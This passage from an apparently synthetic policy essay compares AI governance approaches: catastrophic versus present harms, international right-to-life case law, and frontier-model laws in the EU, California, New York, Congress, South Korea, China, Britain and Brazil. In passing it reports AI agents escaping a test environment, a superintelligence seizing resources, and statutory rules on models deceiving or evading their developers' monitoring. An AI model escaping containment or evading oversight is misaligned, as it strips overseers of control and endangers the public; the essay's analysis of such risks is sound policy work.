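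Governments therefore have a reason to start early. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* argues that society cannot wait for transformative AI to arrive, because the capacity to govern it will take years to build. The paper recommends avoiding heavy regulation in the meantime, so it is a more cautious proposal than Bengio's agency. Germany took a step toward building this capacity in June 2026, when its National Security Council decided to create an AI security institute to provide technical expertise and support risk assessment, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026). But expertise does not give a government power to act on what it learns. Two American state laws on frontier models require disclosure, but Just Security notes that they do not let regulators halt deployment.

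Experts are needed, but they cannot settle every question. An evaluator might establish that scanning every conversation would make a model harder to misuse, but has no special authority to decide whether a company should read millions of private conversations for that purpose, which is a question of privacy and proportionality. Rights institutions also matter for one of Bengio's three dangers, the concentration of power, because independent courts and a free press are among the usual defences against it. A new safety agency would itself be a public authority with extensive powers, and someone would have to supervise how it used them.

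Overall, the argument makes a good case for duties based on capabilities and for a regulator that can test models, but a much weaker one for leaving rights out of the statute.

### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics object to giving catastrophe so much attention, because legislators have limited time and regulators have limited budgets. A company may also find it more comfortable to discuss a future superintelligence than the people its software has wrongly refused a loan. If technology executives lead the debate, they can steer it towards dangers they don't have to act on today.

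The best evidence on whether talk of catastrophic risk distracts from AI's present harms concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments in which 10,800 people read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and job losses. In every group, people were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

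*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, concludes that readers should generally assume that claims of distraction are false. The experiments do not support such a broad conclusion, because they measured what members of the public thought after reading headlines, not how a parliament spends its time. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

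The EU's delay of the high-risk duties is weak evidence for the critics, even though the duties on systemic risk already apply. The legislature gave other reasons for the delay, and work on catastrophic risk did not obviously cause it. The critics' objection is a reasonable warning about budgets, but it has little force against a law that comes with its own staff and money.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

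Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, doubts that present harms and catastrophe are separate subjects. Writers on extinction usually mean what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, an abrupt event that destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to do so. The second type, accumulative risk, builds up through many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Climate change is similar, in that individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

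Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. Fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals control networks of insecure household devices. Governments watch everyone, so people censor themselves, and discriminatory profiling is common. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Because hardly anyone trusts official information, governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

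If this account is right, the proposal for a separate law has a serious flaw. A government that guarded against superintelligence but neglected surveillance and discrimination would be ignoring some of the causes of catastrophe. Enforcing ordinary rights would help prevent catastrophe as well as protect individuals.

One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which began as a local outbreak and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is an awkward example, though, because most societies recovered from it. Another objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity reflects reality and that researchers should develop ways to detect when society is approaching a critical threshold, but does not try to calculate where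 that threshold lies.

The scenario also depends heavily on its trigger, an AI-driven attack on three continents' power grids, which a law aimed purely at catastrophe would try to prevent too. It does not establish how much worse the eroded rights made the outcome. It gives a plausible way for rights violations to contribute to a catastrophe, but does not show how likely this is.

Kasirzadeh proposes oversight that goes beyond rights law, with central control of advanced AI for decisive risks, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies for accumulative risks. Each body would watch a particular sector and share what it finds, as financial regulators do. The network is closer to the EU's mixture of authorities than to a single catastrophe regulator, provided that the EU authorities exchange information.

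### Resilience and institutional reform

The power grid in that scenario is a practical concern today. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure too quickly for safeguards to keep up. One response is to restrict the models, and another is to build resilience so that society can withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong.

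In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. A law that made the leading companies careful would therefore leave much of the danger in place. In their view, making models behave as intended is only one part of a broad set of defences.

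They also think that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They believe many AI executives overlook this, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. Kapoor and colleagues are equally critical of people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, a sceptic may respond to the prediction that AI will cure most diseases by pointing out that clinical trials take years. They accept this point but ask how regulators could make trials faster without defeating their purpose. The same question applies to courts and rights bodies, which provide stability but may be too slow for cases involving AI.

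Their article announces a research organisation, so it is more an agenda than a tested programme. Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. Spare equipment and trained engineers can restore a power grid after a cyberattack. But prevention still matters most against a pathogen that spreads before doctors recognise it, or an AI system that nobody can shut down, because few preparations would be enough.

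Making a service resilient can require the same measures as protecting human rights. If a benefits office uses an AI agent but leaves every refusal to a trained official, it protects claimants from the agent's mistakes. It also still has staff who can decide claims if a cyberattack takes the agent offline.

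## The case that the right to life already requires action on catastrophic risk

A separate law on catastrophic risk needs a legislature willing to pass it. Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that governments must regulate whether they want to or not, because international law already protects the right to life. Their argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* has four steps:

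1. States must protect life against foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies.
2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state from acting against serious or irreversible harm.
3. The risk that AI will cause human extinction is uncertain but not negligible.
4. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce that risk.

If this argument is right, a government that ignores catastrophic risk from AI is breaking existing law. Campaigners could bring that claim to existing courts and UN bodies without waiting for a new treaty.

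### The duty to protect life

The right to life appears in Article 2 of the European Convention and in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty with more than 170 parties. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors the Covenant and publishes general comments, which carry weight as interpretations but do not bind states. In *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, the Committee said that states must protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private persons and entities. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies, but it only has to take reasonable measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on it.

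Some of the general comment's examples resemble risks from frontier models, though it does not mention such models. States should prepare for "massive cyberattacks" that disrupt essential services. They must also take all necessary measures to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to non-state groups. If a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, a government that ignored this would struggle to defend its inaction, whatever it thought about superintelligence. Druzin and colleagues focus on extinction, but these passages provide a stronger basis for action on weapons and cyberattacks.

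The European Court of Human Rights began with a narrower duty. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a London teacher obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, had shot the boy and killed his father in 1988. The family argued that the police had received enough warning to prevent the attack. The court held that the police must take reasonable steps if they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life from someone else's crimes. The family's claim failed because they could not show a point at which the police should have recognised such a risk. Few claims about AI would pass this test, since nobody can identify the future victims.

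Druzin and colleagues therefore rely on cases about dangerous activities and natural hazards. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip in 1993 that buried nearby slum houses and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) concerned mudslides that struck the town of Tyrnauz in July 2000 after officials failed to repair a damaged dam or set up warning posts. The court found that both states had violated the right to life.

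Under these judgments, a state must have laws and authorities that deter threats to life. For dangerous activities, the rules must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision, and require the people in charge to take practical precautions. The public also has a right to information about the danger.

These cases help the argument about AI in two ways. First, the authorities owed protection to everyone living near the hazard, so nobody had to predict which residents would die. Second, no person caused the mudslide, and Druzin and colleagues infer from this that the duty would also cover an AI system that had escaped human control. But both hazards were local, experts understood them, and people had already died when the court ruled. None of this would be true for a judge asked to act before an AI catastrophe.

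### How real and immediate the risk must be

The most helpful European precedent is *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). For decades, criminal gangs, businesses and private individuals dumped, buried and burned waste in an area near Naples known as the Terra dei Fuochi, or "Land of Fires". About 2.9 million people live in its 90 municipalities. The authorities had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s, and a parliamentary inquiry reported rising cancer rates in 1996. Yet the authorities did not begin to map the polluted farmland systematically until the end of 2013. The Italian government argued that nobody had proved that the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness.

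The European Court of Human Rights still required a "real and imminent" risk to life. A real risk is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and an imminent one is close in place and time. The court accepted that the applicants faced such a risk because they had lived for years in municipalities that the state had listed as polluted. They did not have to prove a link between the waste and a specific disease. Citing "a precautionary approach", the judges held that uncertainty about the effects on one person did not remove the state's duty, because investigating the risk was an important part of that duty. Otherwise a state could avoid its obligations by not investigating.

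Heri (2025) calls this a risk-based approach to causality. According to *The Case of Cannavacciuolo et al. (ECtHR)* (2025), a conference presentation, the case was the first involving widespread and complex pollution in which the court accepted a real and imminent risk under Article 2.

The point about investigation applies well to AI. A government that has never had a frontier model tested could not defend itself by saying it knew of no danger. European governments would also struggle to plead ignorance, because they have endorsed a Code of Practice that lists biological weapons and loss of control among the risks companies must assess. In the Naples case, the Italian parliament's own reports similarly made it hard for Italy to plead ignorance.

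The rest of the judgment is less helpful to the argument. Nobody disputed that the waste was there or that dioxins are toxic, and the only doubt was about what the pollution had done to particular people. Experts disagree about whether AI poses a threat of extinction at all, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, and the threat has no specific date or place. A court might find the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack more ascertainable, because testers can measure how much a model helps a novice with laboratory work. The claimants would still have to show that an attack was close enough in time to count as imminent.

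The UN committee does not require a threat to life to be imminent. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which Torres Strait Islanders complained that rising seas would make their islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The committee considered this distant threat but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. It upheld the complaint on other rights instead, so the precedent is weaker than Druzin and colleagues suggest. Their argument that humanity might get only one chance to keep control of a superintelligent system does answer the point about time, because the committee's reasoning depends on governments being able to correct a slow start.

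Their evidence for the third premise is mostly expert opinion. They cite warnings from scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. They also describe how a system might repeatedly improve itself until it surpassed human intelligence, though they concede that returns might diminish. A survey about what could happen does not establish how likely it is. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July 2026 is more concrete evidence, but it was a containment failure that fell far short of extinction.

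How much evidence the third premise needs depends on what action the state is expected to take. If many qualified people warn of extinction, a careful government has good reason to investigate, and that alone could create a duty to test models and collect information. A ban on training larger models would interfere much more with companies and the public, so it should require stronger evidence.

### Whether precaution is a general principle of law

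The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. It says that when serious or irreversible damage is threatened, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Small island states had made the same argument in the climate negotiations the year before, when the science was less settled. Vanuatu's ambassador said they could not wait for proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

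The precautionary principle is well established in environmental law. Many treaties include it, and in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it part of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. In 2024 the tribunal said that states must apply a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases.

AI is not an environmental problem in the usual sense, so Druzin and colleagues have to show that the precautionary principle applies beyond the environment. They point to treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and argue that the principle was always meant to protect people as well as nature. They also cite opposing authorities in their footnotes. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international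 law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that it applied only to the environment. The UN Human Rights Committee endorses precaution in its paragraph on environmental damage and climate change, but even there it asks states only to "pay due regard" to it.

Extending the principle to AI would be reasonable, since human survival seems to deserve at least as much care as a river. But a court could decline to extend it, so the claim that international law "already" requires action is too strong.

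The argument is stronger within the EU. In *Artegodan* (2002), a case about slimming drugs, the EU's General Court treated precaution as a general principle of EU law that also covers public health and consumer safety. The drafters of the Code of Practice also invoked the principle.

The International Court of Justice strengthened part of the argument in July 2025, in an advisory opinion on climate change requested by the UN General Assembly. The court concluded that customary law requires states to use due diligence, the care expected of a responsible government, to prevent significant harm to the climate. It said the standard is strict because the threat is so grave, and that states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay preventive action. A state can be responsible if it fails to regulate private companies' emissions. The court also held that human rights law requires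 states to protect the climate.

Advisory opinions are not binding, but this one has the structure that Druzin and colleagues need, in which private companies create the danger and the state is at fault for failing to regulate them. But the judges could draw on decades of climate science that governments had reviewed line by line, and on treaties with almost universal membership. Scientists have reached no comparable agreement about extinction from AI, and even the Council of Europe's Framework Convention is not yet in force.

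Lawyers also disagree about whether the precautionary principle obliges states to act or only justifies action they choose to take. Even the weaker reading could matter in practice, because a state could rely on it if an AI company claimed that a restriction violated its property rights or a trade agreement. EU courts have repeatedly allowed protective measures before the reality and seriousness of a risk were fully apparent.

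Druzin and colleagues' most ambitious suggestion is that states should keep AI products off the market until developers prove that the potential harms, including existential ones, are fully understood. Developers hold most of the information, but nobody fully understands any frontier model, so this rule would keep all frontier models off the market. Druzin and colleagues admit that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. In its 2010 judgment on pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty before it.

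Critics object that precaution ignores the benefits lost by going without a technology. John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that AI's benefits are certain while its existential risks are disputed, and would postpone regulation until regulators know more. Opponents of AI regulation often cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle can forbid both action and inaction. But Sunstein accepted a large margin of safety against possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, as long as regulators chose the cheapest effective measures. Druzin and colleagues point out that his position therefore supports regulation of existential risk more than it undermines it.

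### Who could bring a case

Even a clear duty is hard to enforce if nobody can go to court. The European Court of Human Rights does not accept an *actio popularis*, a case brought on behalf of the public. Applicants must normally show that the state's conduct affects them directly.

The court made an exception for climate change in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). Four women and a Swiss association complained that the government was doing too little to protect them from global warming. The association represented more than 2,500 women aged 64 and over, according to Greenpeace's *Victory for Swiss senior women for climate protection*. The four women lost because they did not meet an especially high threshold for counting as victims. But the court let the association act for its members, citing the importance of collective action and of sharing burdens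 fairly between generations. It found that Switzerland had violated Article 8, on private and family life, and Article 6, on access to a court, but did not rule on the right to life.

An organisation worried about AI could make much the same case for standing, because the harm might be irreversible, future generations have no vote, and no individual is affected more than others. But nine months after the Swiss judgment, the judges in *Cannavacciuolo* refused to hear several associations because its rules applied only to climate change and they saw no other special reason to make an exception. They also turned away individuals who could not show that they lived in the polluted area. On this reasoning, a campaign group or an ordinary citizen would probably fail if they complained about the risk of extinction from AI.

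National courts offer another route. They have their own rules on standing, and some are more generous to associations. States must also report periodically to the UN committee, which can criticise a government's record on AI even if no victim has complained. The committee cannot force a government to legislate, though its criticism can be embarrassing.

### Harm in other countries

A model trained in California could help cause deaths in Europe. Under *General comment No. 36*, a state must regulate companies based in its territory if their activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar view of cross-border environmental damage in a 2017 advisory opinion.

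The European Court of Human Rights is more cautious. On the day of the Swiss climate judgment, it decided *Duarte Agostinho*, a complaint by six young people from Portugal against their own country and 32 others. It refused to hold that the other 32 owed them duties merely because emissions contribute to warming everywhere. By the same logic, someone in Portugal could not use the Convention to make France regulate a French AI company more strictly.

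This matters less for extinction, because a disaster that killed everyone would also kill the people of the country where it began. Each state with a frontier laboratory therefore has a duty to its own population. The greater obstacle is that most of these laboratories are in the United States and China, which are not parties to the European Convention. The United States has ratified the Covenant but does not allow individuals to complain to the UN committee. China has signed it but never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life is also customary law and so binds every state, but that gives no one a court in which to sue either country.

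European governments can still control which models companies sell in Europe, but they have much less influence over what happens inside an American laboratory before a release.

### What states would have to do

Like the Convention's other duties, the duty to protect life falls on states, not on AI developers. Under the UN's guiding principles, companies should respect human rights, but these principles are not binding.

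Governments have considerable freedom in how they protect life. In the Swiss case, the European Court of Human Rights gave states little discretion over whether to aim for effective climate protection, but wide discretion over how to achieve it. Switzerland lost because it had acted too slowly and had never quantified its limits on national emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise. The judges could examine this because governments had already agreed on a temperature goal and scientists could estimate how much carbon could be emitted within it. Governments have not agreed on an acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe, so a court would have no similar standard for judging a national policy.

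Judges could more easily condemn a state that had done nothing, or that had known of a danger for years and responded haphazardly. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the court gave Italy two years to adopt a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring system and a public information platform. A similar order on AI might require a government to have the most capable models tested, supervise their developers and tell the public what it learns. The court would be unlikely to set a compute threshold or decide which capabilities should keep a model off the market.

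EU member states could answer much of such a complaint by pointing to the AI Act's duties on systemic risk and the Commission's power to enforce them. Their weakest point might be public information, which the court particularly emphasizes, because companies that follow the Code of Practice have to publish at most a summary of their safety reports.

Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave open what form regulation should take. If their argument succeeds, states must act with due diligence, which means investigating the risk, passing effective laws in good time and supervising the companies that create it. A licensing agency might satisfy that duty, as might compulsory testing backed by strict liability, and the right to life does not determine which a legislature should choose.

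## How other countries divide the task

Human rights law leaves governments free to choose how they protect life, and they have chosen differently. California and New York deal with catastrophic risk in separate statutes. South Korea covers both catastrophic risk and rights in a single act. China concentrates on content and public order, while Britain relies on its existing regulators. Brazil's Senate has passed a bill that begins with the rights of the people AI affects. Three proposals on frontier models are before the US Congress.

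| Regime | Harm that triggers duties | Who has duties | Use inside the developer | Disclosure | Enforcement | What an affected person can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Harm to health, safety or rights from listed uses; systemic risk from the strongest models | Providers and deployers; extra duties for models presumed dangerous above 10^25 operations | Disputed | Files and risk reports for authorities; some public summaries | National authorities; the Commission for general-purpose models | A complaint and, in practice from December 2027, an explanation |
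| California (SB 53) | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Covered expressly | Public safety framework and release reports; confidential summaries on internal use | Attorney General | Nothing, except for whistleblowers |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Catastrophic harm, much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | Public safety framework; incident reports | Mainly the Department of Financial Services | Nothing |
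| US federal proposals | Dangerous frontier models | Frontier developers | Covered by SAFE AI | Varies by bill | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Liability to third parties under SAFE AI |
| South Korea | Serious effects on life, safety or rights; risks from very large systems | AI businesses, including foreign ones | Not mentioned | Notices and labels for users; risk reports for the ministry | Science ministry | An explanation, as a general principle |
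| China | Unlawful content, threats to security, harm to personal rights | Mainly providers of public services | Generally exempt | Security assessments, algorithm filings, labels | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | An explanation, and refusal of fully automated decisions, under privacy law |
| UK | Depends on existing law | Depends on existing law | No general duty | No general duty | Existing regulators | Claims under equality, data protection and human rights law |
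| Brazil (bill) | Harm to fundamental rights | Developers, distributors and deployers | Development before release is exempt | Impact assessments with public conclusions | Data protection authority and sector regulators | An explanation, a challenge and human review |

### California's numerical definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. A single incident must cause the harm, and in that incident the model must do one of the following:

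- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition would not cover software that wrongly refused benefits to 100,000 people, no matter how many of them lost their homes, or the slow erosion of institutions that Kasirzadeh describes. California's list also omits harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must assess. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and information that people could find in much the same form without a model.

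The numbers are less precise in practice than they look. Officials can count casualties after a disaster, but the developer has to judge beforehand whether a risk of more than 50 casualties is "foreseeable and material", and the act sets no minimum probability for that.

### Who California covers

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Later training counts towards the total, as it does in the EU. All these developers must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report serious incidents, but most of the other duties fall only on those whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A company with little revenue but wealthy backers could therefore build a model as dangerous as a larger developer's and avoid most of the act's duties. The legislature acknowledged in its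 findings that smaller developers' models might need further legislation.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs in California's SB 53, according to remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). SB 53 therefore did not require release reports for those models. McCandlish warned that this threshold on its own could miss capable models, and said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to change them.

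### What California's developers must do

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company identifies and addresses dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. When the company releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. As in the EU, the company decides how much risk is tolerable, so it can limit its obligations by promising little. The law does penalize companies that break their published promises or mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

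California's SB 53 is clearer than EU law about models that a company uses only internally. It explicitly covers internal use, whereas Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls the EU position an open question. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. The company must send a summary of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries, because the act exempts them from California's public records law.

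Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control and the theft of a model's parameters count only if they kill or injure someone. A model's use of deception to escape its developer's monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. So even with a lower compute threshold, the Hugging Face break-in might not have been reportable. Under the EU's Code, a company must report a stolen model within five days, whether or not anybody is hurt.

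### Enforcement and whistleblowers

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The EU's AI Office can test a model, but SB 53 gives no official a similar power. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For the smallest company with full duties, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU could fine the same company €15 million.

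The whistleblower rules matter more because the state has few other ways to learn what is happening. A developer may not punish or silence employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let employees report anonymously through an internal channel and tell them every month what the company has done in response. In court, the employee has to show only that reporting the danger probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

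These rules apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, so an employee could report a danger in one that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But they protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found such a danger while doing other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

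### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act close to California's SB 53.

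New York's final RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act has two tiers of duties. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that the heavier tier applies to large frontier developers, which must publish and follow a safety framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, as in California.

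New York's enforcement could still be stronger. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, has broad powers to write and enforce rules. It could therefore respond to some new dangers without waiting for the legislature. To do this well, it will need to recruit people who understand frontier models.

### Three proposals in Congress

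For much of 2026 it looked as though Congress might weaken these state laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump had signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In June 2026 Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. According to its summary, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would still set uniform national standards in place of a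 patchwork of state rules.

Demands on Congress grew after the summer's containment failures. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and no override of strong state laws (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

By December none of the three main proposals would have overridden stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in how much the government would decide for itself:

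- *FRONTIER*, in a revised version from Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models. Obernolte has not formally joined it.
- *MONITOR*, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Independent organisations would again do the checking.
- *SAFE AI*, from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet standards set by the government.

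SAFE AI goes furthest. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and set a minimum level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. The EU's rules are weaker on internal use and acceptable risk.

But SAFE AI is far from becoming law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline in November, and a discussion draft followed. Maloy is the only Republican behind it. The emergency power to stop a dangerous model would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after enactment. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the proposal's biggest problem.

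### South Korea's combined act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes closest to the EU's combination of rights and frontier safety. It regulates "high-impact" systems, which can seriously affect life, safety or fundamental rights in fields such as healthcare, hiring, lending and public services. The businesses responsible must manage the risks, arrange human supervision and explain results as far as is technically possible. A separate article covers systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet further criteria from the science ministry. Businesses must assess and reduce the risks of these systems throughout their life and report the results to the ministry.

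Each half is weaker than its European counterpart. Businesses need only make an effort to assess how high-impact AI affects fundamental rights, although public bodies should give priority to products that come with such an assessment. The act states as a principle that affected people should be able to get a meaningful explanation, but sets no fine for failing to provide one. The maximum fine under the act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. Efficient models can fall below the frontier threshold, as they can with California's.

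South Korea has a combined act, the AI Basic Act, but leaves part of the task to other statutes. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) also lists the country's laws on personal information, networks and product liability. A person who wants to refuse a fully automated decision has to rely on the personal information law.

### China's rules on content, labelling and security

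China has no general AI act. Kyrychenko and colleagues list other laws and rules that apply to AI: the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, and rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so they do not cover a dangerous model that a laboratory keeps for internal use.

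In China, AI providers must prevent output that threatens state power or national unity, discriminates, or violates privacy. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has needed labels, some visible to users and some hidden in the file's data.

Chinese officials have set pass marks for AI models, which the EU's Code avoids. Under technical guidance from February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Regulators can evidently set numerical limits for a general-purpose model, and a European version might set a pass mark for requests about pathogens. In China, however, the forbidden material includes political criticism, so a model can pass the safety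 test only by restricting what its users can read.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is not binding. The Personal Information Protection Law gives people some protection against companies. They can demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and can refuse a decision made only by software. They have much less protection against the state, because the authorities that enforce the rules on AI also decide what people may say.

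### Britain's regulators and the Manchester Compact

Britain has no general AI statute either. Since a 2023 White Paper, the government has asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and the ability to contest decisions, within their own fields. The data protection regulator deals with personal data, for example, and the medicines regulator with medical devices. A claimant refused by a benefits agent could rely on equality law, data protection law and the Human Rights Act, as Bridges did against South Wales Police. People can therefore go to court without waiting for new legislation, but no one has to assess a frontier model before its release.

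Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has the expertise to evaluate advanced models. But it lacks a regulator's powers, so it depends on developers' cooperation and cannot order a company to delay a model.

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. The compact could influence countries that European law cannot reach, but it is only a proposal, and governments would still have to turn its principles into duties for companies.

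### Brazil's bill

Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill sets out people's rights before companies' duties. Anyone affected by AI would have the right to know that they are dealing with it, as well as rights to privacy and freedom from unlawful discrimination. People affected by high-risk systems could also demand an explanation of a decision, challenge it and ask a human to review it.

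Brazil's AI bill is better for the benefits claimant than the EU's AI Act, which provides an explanation of a decision but relies on other laws for the right to challenge it. The bill also bans some uses, requires impact assessments for high-risk systems and allows fines of up to 50 million reais, or 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil.

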